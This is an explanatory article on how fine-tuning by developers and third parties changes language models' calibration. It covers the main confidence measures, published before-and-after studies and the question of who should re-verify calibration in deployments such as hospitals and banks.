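# Who must re-verify a model's calibration after third parties fine-tune it

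## What calibration is and who handles a model after release

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often the model is right. A language model (an AI system that produces text) is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, about 60% of those at 60%, and so on. Organisations depend on calibration when they let software act on confident answers and send doubtful ones to a person.

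A developer may measure a model's calibration at release, but other organisations then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can change the model's answers, its confidence or both, so the developer's measurement may no longer describe the model that people use. Someone has to measure calibration again, but it is not obvious who, because up to four organisations handle the model between its first training and its daily use.

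### Calibration and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model can be accurate but badly calibrated, for instance if it is right 95% of the time but always reports 60% confidence. It can also be calibrated without being very accurate. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its scores which answers are wrong. They also compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. The more useful one is less confident when it is wrong, because a reader then knows which answers to check.

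Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, and it depends on the questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it over a particular distribution of questions and answers. This matters because a model calibrated on trivia may be poorly calibrated on loan files. A calibration claim made at release therefore covers one version of a model on one set of questions. A customer who fine-tunes the model changes it, and usually changes the questions too.

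### Three confidence signals

Before anyone can compare confidence with correctness, they have to decide what counts as the model's confidence. There are three common choices.

The oldest uses token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these along an answer $y$ to a question $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer:

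$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

In a multiple-choice test, the probability a model assigns to the letter "B" can serve directly as its confidence in that answer. Longer answers are harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability of any one wording is not the probability that the model means Paris. The product of the token probabilities also becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers often take its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens.

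Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids this problem. The tester asks the same question many times, groups the replies by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven out of ten replies mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that the method works even on services that do not reveal token probabilities. However, it requires running the model several times per question.

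The third signal is a percentage the model states when the tester asks for one. Users also infer confidence from hedging and refusals, but these have no number attached.

A model's probabilities can be calibrated while the percentages it states in its answers are not, because different processes produce them. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the probabilities tend to be calibrated right after a model's first training. Suppose the model puts 70% on its top answer across many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its training error, and training tends to find improvements that easy. Ordinary training doesn't correct a stated percentage in this way. It treats "90%" like any other text and rewards the model for resembling what people write, whether or not the answer before it was right.

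Measured calibration can differ greatly depending on whether confidence is taken from a model's token probabilities or from the confidence it states. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of ten-choice questions. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.085 with token probabilities and 0.625 with stated confidence. Stated confidence did worse in all five of the paper's main models. On easier benchmarks, the difference was mostly near zero or reversed, so stated confidence is not always worse. The models tested have at most eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models, but outside organisations often tune models of this size.

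Even a single confidence signal can change with the prompt used to measure it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probability of each model's answer after different prompts, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and the correctness label fixed. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Changing the prompt also changed which signal was better calibrated in eight of 20 combinations of model and dataset. A calibration figure is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with the signal and prompt used, and a re-test that uses a different prompt may detect a change that fine-tuning did not cause.

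### How to put a number on it

The standard measures need two inputs per answer: a confidence score $\hat{p}_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To illustrate these measures, suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 at 0.6, of which 24 are right.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence. It then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

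$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the example, the first bin is 80% accurate at 0.9 confidence, a gap of 0.1, and the second bin has no gap, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so overconfidence and underconfidence look alike. Opposite errors inside one bin cancel out, and the result changes with the number and boundaries of the bins. A low ECE also doesn't mean that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a model that always predicts the base rate gets an ECE of zero. Here 72 of the 100 answers are right, so a model that assigned 0.72 to every answer would look perfect.

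**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has 0.81. At 0.6 the errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The Brier score is their average, $(48 \times 0.01 + 12 \times 0.81 + 24 \times 0.16 + 16 \times 0.36)/100 = 0.198$. On average, a forecaster gets the lowest Brier score by reporting the true probabilities, which is why statisticians call it a proper scoring rule. But the score also depends on things other than calibration. Only $0.6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.006$ of the 0.198 comes from miscalibration. The other 0.192 reflects how often the model is right and how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the Brier score rises after fine-tuning, the model may have become worse calibrated, or it may just be getting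 more questions wrong.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer $x^+$ has a higher confidence score $\hat{s}$ than a randomly chosen wrong one $x^-$, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(\hat{s}(x^+) > \hat{s}(x^-)\bigr)$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The example gives 0.62. AUROC does not depend on the overall level of the scores, so subtracting 0.3 from every confidence leaves it unchanged.

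**The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR)** also measures ranking, but it can handle answers that are partly good, such as translations graded on a scale. The tester throws out answers from the least confident upwards and plots the average quality of what remains. PRR then compares the area under that curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always throws out the worst answer first:

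$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{conf}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means worse answers tend to get higher confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, used PRR instead of ECE because its quality scores for translation and question answering were continuous. The paper calls what PRR measures "calibration", but PRR, like AUROC, does not measure whether answers given 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time.

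PRR values from different papers may not be comparable either. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the whole rejection curve. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) stops at 50% rejection, on the grounds that nobody would reject more than half of the output. An earlier version, in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), replaces rejected answers with correct ones instead of dropping them. On the 100 example answers, these three methods give PRRs of 0.26, 0.22 and 0.24.

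The table scores the same 100 answers under three sets of confidence numbers, with PRR taken over the whole curve.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 0.72 on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 | 0 |

The second row shows recalibration, which maps confidence to observed accuracy. This corrects the confidence scores without changing their ranking. The scores in the third row have the same ECE as those in the second but are useless for finding mistakes. A re-test therefore needs at least one measure of calibration and at least one of how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

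### How a model gets trained, and trained again

In pretraining, the developer trains a model on a huge body of text to predict the next token. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe the result as a base that others can adapt to many tasks. The later steps need a line or two each:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs.
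- Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, so that the model answers a question where it might otherwise just continue the text.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly.
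- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without the second model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
- Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a cheap way to carry out any of this tuning. The original weights $W_0$ stay frozen and training adjusts only a small addition, so that $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices.

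A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while rank-8 adapters for it hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. This saving is a large part of why a hospital supplier or a university department can tune a model at all.

Customers can use much the same methods as developers. OpenAI's fine-tuning documentation lists supervised, DPO and reinforcement methods. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers supervised tuning and reinforcement tuning in which the customer writes the function that scores the answers (*Customize your model to improve its performance for your use case*). Customers often start from a model that its developer has already tuned. *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* used LoRA to tune Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to grade patients before surgery. Any change in calibration from this second round of tuning is in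 addition to any change the developer's own tuning caused.

### One model, two routes

Meta is the base developer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example. It trained the original model and released it in 2024, along with a chat version. The model can then reach users in two quite different ways.

On the first route, a hospital software supplier downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model on old radiology reports to pick out fractures. It sells the result to a hospital, which runs it on its own servers. The supplier is the fine-tuner and the hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Meta doesn't see the supplier's training data or the tuned model, and may not know that the product exists.

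The supplier and the hospital are invented, but this kind of fine-tuning is ordinary. *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs* describes tuning Llama 3.1 8B to write interpretive laboratory reports, and *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* fine-tunes similar small models for the fracture task. A systematic review, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, suggests that health systems may prefer this route because privacy, cost and local control all favour a model that stays inside the institution. Some base developers already make whoever adapts the model responsible for checking it. Google tells those who adapt MedGemma, its open-weight medical model, to validate the adapted version before putting it into production.

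On the second route, a bank that wants a model to read mortgage applications uploads labelled examples to Amazon Bedrock, a service for tuning and running models. The bank is both fine-tuner and deployer. Amazon is the host, the company whose servers tune the model and run the tuned version. Meta is still the base developer, although it has no part in the transaction.

The host and the base developer are often the same company, but not always. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Llama 3.1 8B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku alongside Amazon's own Nova models. OpenAI develops base models and hosts customers' tuned versions, but it is ending self-serve tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing customers cannot start new self-serve tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, but models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying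 base model. Some businesses will therefore depend for a time on tuned models that they can no longer retrain at OpenAI. If a re-test finds a problem, they can still correct the scores or change the cut-off.

### What goes wrong if nobody re-tests

Suppose the bank accepts any extracted figure with a confidence of 0.85 or more and sends the rest to a loan officer. This is a normal way to use such scores. Microsoft describes it in the documentation for Content Understanding, its service that extracts data from documents. The service gives each field a score from 0 to 1, and high scores allow processing without manual review. Microsoft lists mortgage applications among the uses.

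The bank chose its cut-off by testing the model before tuning, when answers scored at 0.9 were right 90% of the time. After tuning, the model behaves like the one in the worked example. Sixty answers in every hundred reach customers without review, and 12 of them are wrong, twice the six the bank had planned for. The loan officers will not notice, because they see only the other 40 answers, where the scores are still accurate. An ECE of 0.06 would not alarm many people either.

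Fine-tuning can also push the scores of individual answers across the cut-off for human review. *Confident in a Confidence Score* describes a model that was asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place. It answered correctly with a score of 0.39 before tuning, and wrongly with a score of 0.70 after. If people checked only answers scoring below 0.5, they would have reviewed the correct answer but not the wrong one.

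The hospital relies on doctors to catch the model's errors. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) argue in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* that doctors can do this more easily when the model's wrong predictions have low confidence. If a fine-tuned model wrongly reports "no fracture" with 0.95 confidence, the doctor loses that cue. If the model is underconfident, too many reports go to a radiologist, and the hospital loses the time it bought the system to save.

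A model's high confidence scores can be unreliable even before a customer fine-tunes it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found that acting on the top confidence level was unsafe for most of them. The paper explains that an error of 0.25 at that level means a model that is about 95% sure is right about 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the exception, with an error of 0.008, so good calibration at that level is possible but has to be checked for each model.

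Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) similarly tells customers to set acceptance thresholds field by field and to recalibrate them whenever they switch models. The guide reports the quality of its confidence scores only as AUROC, which cannot show whether an old threshold still works, so customers have to test that themselves. The advice concerns a switch from one named model to another. Fine-tuning also produces a new model, but a team that has only added some of its own data may not think of it as a switch.

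## How developers' own tuning changes calibration, and what they report

Most customers fine-tune a chat model, so they start with whatever calibration remains after the developer's own tuning. Pretraining tends to leave a model's token probabilities well calibrated. Instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training then often make the model overconfident, though supervised tuning on suitable data can correct much of this. Developers rarely publish figures showing how well calibrated a particular model is after tuning.

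### Why pretraining tends to calibrate a model

The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, added up over the training text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the training text contains many yes-or-no questions that the model cannot tell apart by difficulty, and "yes" is right for 60% of them. If the model gives "yes" a probability $p$ each time, its average loss is $-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1-p)$. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when $p = 0.6$. It rises to 0.696 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.693 at $p = 0.5$, so overconfidence and underconfidence both increase it. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make the general argument that minimising this loss also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance, between the model's probabilities and the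 frequencies in its data.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this argument from single tokens to whole answers grouped by meaning. The correction described earlier, which lowers the probability of an overconfident top answer, must then apply to every wording of that answer. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any correction that is easy to learn.

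Whether a correction is easy to learn depends on what the model can compute before it starts writing. To make all "Paris" answers less likely, the model has to adjust its first token, so it must estimate at that point how its answers would be distributed. This estimate doesn't require knowing the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only that calibration is equivalent to the absence of useful corrections. They prove weaker versions of their other claims, so their case depends heavily on their experiments.

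The researchers sampled 50 answers per question from models of between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, covering more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answering style. Two of the datasets contained trivia and factual questions, and two contained mathematics problems. Base models, which have had pretraining only, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident. On school mathematics problems, the researchers also trained small adapters to predict a model's spread of answers from the question alone. Models whose spread was easier to predict were also better calibrated.

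In the same experiments, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems, an exception unrelated to tuning. For example, a model's most common answer might appear in only 60% of the samples but be right almost every time, which gives a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy near 1. The theory predicts miscalibration here because a model usually can't forecast the result of a long calculation before doing it.

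Current commercial models often reason before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. Neither the training nor the answering style matches the conditions under which Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration, so a buyer has no theoretical reason to assume that such a model is well calibrated. It may still be, as GPT-5.2 was at its top confidence level on the proof-filling test described earlier.

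### How rewards and preferences sharpen confidence

Reinforcement learning changes what the training optimises. Take the same yes-or-no questions and pay a binary reward: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says "yes" with probability $p$ earns on average

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

This rises all the way to $p = 1$, so the best policy is to say "yes" every time, even though "yes" is right only 60% of the time. The model is no less accurate, but its probability no longer indicates how often it is right.

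Xie and colleagues describe how this happens in PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms. Each update moves probability towards answers that received above-average reward. An answer with a slight advantage gains a little probability with each update, and over many updates its probability approaches 1.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this limits the sharpening without preventing it. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\bar r(y)$ the average reward for answer $y$, the optimum is

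$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the model starts out calibrated, with 60% on "yes", and $\beta$ is 0.1. Tuning then raises the odds on "yes" from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{2} \approx 11$, a probability of about 92%. A weaker penalty (a smaller $\beta$) brings the probability closer to 100%.

Benchmark scoring also discourages models from admitting doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Even an unlikely guess then has a better expected score than abstaining, so a developer that trains towards such benchmarks trains the model to guess.

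Human preferences add another source of error, because people don't only reward correctness. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) summarise two findings on this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the reward models used in RLHF often favour confident responses, whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which the tuned model concentrates on the preferred answer and neglects others that may be correct.

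DPO does without a reward model but has a similar weakness. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before DPO and $\sigma$ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer has gained relative to the rejected one. As Xie and colleagues point out, nothing in it ties the absolute probability of an answer to how often such answers are right.

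Nakkiran and colleagues compared the original Mistral-7B with two tuned versions, one with supervised instruction tuning and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the result fits the difference between the training objectives.

### Six models before and after tuning

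Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense provide the clearest recent comparison of calibration before and after tuning. They tested the developers' published base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the answer letter.

They also separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, the fixed layout that marks which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. They tested each tuned model once with a plain prompt, as if it were a base model, and once with its template.

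| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
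| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

In the paper, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7%, ECE by 13.1% and the Brier score by 6.5%, and the template added another 1.1%, 2.74% and 1.5%. These are differences in points, not relative changes. ECE tripled from 0.062 to 0.193 with instruction tuning, and the template brought the average to 0.22, more than three and a half times the base figure. A reader who took the paper's total ECE increase of "15.8%" as relative would expect an ECE of only about 0.07.

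The average Brier score rose from 0.153 to 0.232. Accuracy improved over the same steps, which on its own would usually lower the score, so worse calibration more than cancelled the gain. The prompt template accounts for about a sixth of the total rise in ECE. Most of the rise comes from the tuned weights, and a customer can't remove it by changing the template.

The size of the effect varies by model. Tuning nearly doubled Llama 3.1 70B's ECE and raised Gemma 3 4B's almost sevenfold. The larger model in each family did better after tuning, but two sizes per family provide only weak evidence of a pattern. The comparison also treats each developer's whole recipe as one step, so it cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the preference training that followed.

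The paper says that it counts all four options of each question as predictions, but the reported numbers fit a calculation on the chosen answer alone. Gemma 3 4B with the template is right 58% of the time and has a reported Brier score of 0.416. If it were completely certain of every choice, it would score 0.42 on chosen answers and 0.21 over all four options. No set of probabilities could push the all-options score above about 0.32 at that accuracy. This doesn't affect the before-and-after comparison, but anyone who compares these figures with another paper's needs to know which answers each paper counts.

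### Higher confidence in the assistant's own answers

The same researchers then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options, so the answers attributed to the model included many it would not have chosen.

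The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability of "true" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct, a percentage, and a choice of words from "very low" to "very high". On average, confidence was higher in the assistant's turn by 0.158, 0.181 and 0.268 respectively, and ECE was higher by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261. The pattern also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2's confidence also rose, by between 0.076 and 0.222 depending on the measure.

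Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and recommend asking for confidence as if the user had supplied the answer, which requires no training. But the two prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. When requesting a percentage, the assistant version used the phrase "your answer" and the user version used "the answer", so part of the effect may come from that wording. The effect also varied between models. On MMLU, the stated percentage moved by only 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.354 for Qwen3 30B.

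For a customer such as the bank in the earlier example, the layout of the confidence question is therefore part of the system being tested. If the developer measured confidence with the answer in the user's turn, but the bank's software asks the model "how sure are you of your answer?", the bank will see more overconfidence than the developer did, even before any fine-tuning.

### Is stated confidence any better?

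Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that earlier work found some cases in which tuned models made up for worse token probabilities with better stated confidence. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that for models tuned with human feedback, confidence stated in words was better calibrated than the models' probabilities. The comparison by Karmakar and Chatterjee described earlier also found the difference near zero or reversed on easier benchmarks.

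In the six-model study, by contrast, the tuned models were less well calibrated than the base models. When the researchers asked for confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models with the chat template. When they used the probability of "true" instead, the average ECE was lower, at 0.10 for the base models and 0.29 for the tuned models.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The six-model study asked about every option, so three of every four answers it showed were wrong. A model that replies "90%" to nearly everything does terribly on that test, but much better if it is asked only about answers it chose and mostly got right. The tuned models replied roughly like that. When answers were placed in the models' own turn, their confidence across the four options of a question added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending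 on the method, although only one option could be correct. Stated confidence can therefore look acceptable on easy questions, where high numbers happen to be right, but a customer whose work includes hard cases has little reason to rely on it untested.

### When supervised tuning hurts and when it helps

Supervised fine-tuning can either preserve or harm calibration, and the result seems to depend largely on the choice of data. Judging by the training objective alone, it should be safe, since it uses the same loss as pretraining.

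Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that supervised instruction tuning made several open models overconfident on MMLU. Each tuning example gives one response to an instruction, so the training target is 100% for every token of that response, although many others would have been acceptable. Label smoothing softens the target. With a smoothing rate $\varepsilon$ and $K$ possible tokens, the target becomes

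$$(1-\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K} \ \text{ for the given token and } \ \frac{\varepsilon}{K} \ \text{ for each other token}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the training aims at about 90% for the given token, and a model that goes beyond this pays for it.

The researchers tuned three models on three public instruction datasets, with and without smoothing. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, tuned on Tulu 3, ECE on MMLU was 0.341 without smoothing and 0.020 with it. For Llama 3 8B, tuned on the same data, it was 0.050 without smoothing and 0.012 with it. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. The choice of dataset also affected calibration. Without smoothing, Llama 3 8B's ECE on MMLU was 0.113 after tuning on Alpaca and 0.038 after tuning on OpenHermes. Two fine-tuners could therefore start with the same weights, use the same method and end up with a threefold difference in ECE.

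Smoothing did little to improve the calibration of Llama 3 models with one and three billion parameters. According to the paper, a small model with a very large vocabulary can't easily concentrate its probability on one token, so it is less prone to the overconfidence that smoothing corrects. Smoothing also does not correct underconfidence.

The paper also offers a theory of why supervised tuning harms calibration. The tuning data and the later test questions come from different distributions. An upper bound on calibration error for unfamiliar data gets looser as the model's internal features become more alike, and other researchers have found that fine-tuning reduces the variety of those features. A looser bound allows for worse calibration, but it does not show that calibration will worsen or by how much.

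In a follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned models on the Tulu 3 and OpenHermes datasets, which consist mostly of text in widely used languages, and tested them on benchmarks in 29 and 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Across the 42-language benchmark, tuning Gemma 2 2B on OpenHermes raised its average ECE from 0.051 to 0.317 and its average accuracy from 33% to 37%. Smoothing brought the ECE down to 0.044 with almost the same accuracy.

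The paper says that calibration worsened across all languages, but Mistral-7B's average ECE on the 29-language benchmark fell from 0.150 to 0.132 after tuning on OpenHermes and to 0.129 after tuning on Tulu 3. Accuracy rose in both cases, which probably helped lower ECE. The two papers share their first three authors and much of their method, so they are not fully independent confirmations.

Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence that supervised tuning can help calibration. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways, each for 1,600 steps on the same data from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label as the model's confidence. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes".

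| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but its table shows that ECE fell under both and only DPO's AUROC got worse. ECE fell because the released model was overconfident before the experiment began, as Qwen's developers had already finished it with reinforcement learning. The researchers say that higher accuracy alone closed part of the gap. If average confidence had stayed constant, this would explain most of the fall under GRPO and about two-thirds of it under DPO. The experiment shows that supervised tuning repaired a model that reinforcement learning had made overconfident, but not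 how much reinforcement learning damages a well-calibrated one.

Sharpening is visible in the detailed results from Xie and colleagues, who sorted the released model's answers to a set of yes-or-no reading questions into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the ten, average confidence rounded to 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 65% to almost 100%. After supervised tuning, the groups' average confidence ranged from 0.61 to 0.99 and was close to accuracy in every group.

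This affects anyone who uses a confidence threshold. The researchers built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions sent for lookup only from 25% to 31%, because very few answers had scores in between. With the supervised version, the same change increased the share from under 2% to 84%. A bank that wanted to send a few more doubtful applications to its loan officers could do so by raising the threshold on the supervised model, but hardly could with the released one.

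The result has two important limits. The training examples came from the same seven benchmarks as the test questions and included practice at judging whether an answer was correct. In the DPO data, the rejected responses were random wrong labels or, for mathematics and trivia, empty text, whereas a commercial developer would use human comparisons of plausible answers.

The limits help reconcile these findings with those of Huang and colleagues. Supervised tuning calibrated the model on questions like those it had trained on, whereas instruction tuning on general data made models overconfident on an exam they hadn't trained for. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues likewise gives reason to expect calibration only on data like the training data. A developer's supervised tuning may therefore leave a model well calibrated on the developer's test set but poorly calibrated on a hospital's reports.

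Other evidence suggests that overconfidence from tuning can be corrected afterwards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's probabilities to adjust those of a tuned model, without labelled answers. For a Llama 3.1 8B model that had gone through supervised tuning and DPO, this cut ECE on medical exam questions from 0.252 to 0.054. The base model can come from a different developer. Using Google's Gemma 3 12B reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070. Developers could apply such corrections before release, and customers can't tell from the release documents whether they have.

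### What developers publish

In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine reported results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none reported calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense intend the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases, but it covers most of the models that outside organisations are likely to build on.

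They blame the lack of calibration results more on convention than on difficulty. Many of the benchmarks in those documents are multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics or coding tests, where the tester already knows which answers are right. To report calibration on these tests, a developer would only have to choose a confidence signal, record it and add a column to the table. Open-ended writing is harder, because researchers haven't agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for a long text.

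The exception they name is the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI (2023) published calibration curves from before and after post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining. On a subset of MMLU, ECE rose about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074, after post-training with PPO. OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Later OpenAI releases in the review did not include this before-and-after comparison.

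For these figures, OpenAI plotted the probability of all four options for each question. The three options the model didn't choose were mostly wrong and mostly had low probability, so including them makes the ECE smaller. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 90%, is right 70% of the time, and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other three options. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.2 for the chosen answer. Each other option has a probability of about 0.033 and is right 10% of the time, a gap of about 0.067. The average gap over all four options is 0.1, half the gap on the answers a user would see. If GPT-4's errors followed this pattern, its ECE of 0.074 would correspond to about 0.15 on chosen answers.

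Results on one subject may not carry over to another either. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. When GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability, only 55% were right. Both models are now old, but they show how much calibration can differ between consecutive models from one developer. A hospital switching between them could have met an error of about 3 percentage points or about 40 at the top of the scale, and it could not have told which from GPT-4's MMLU curves alone.

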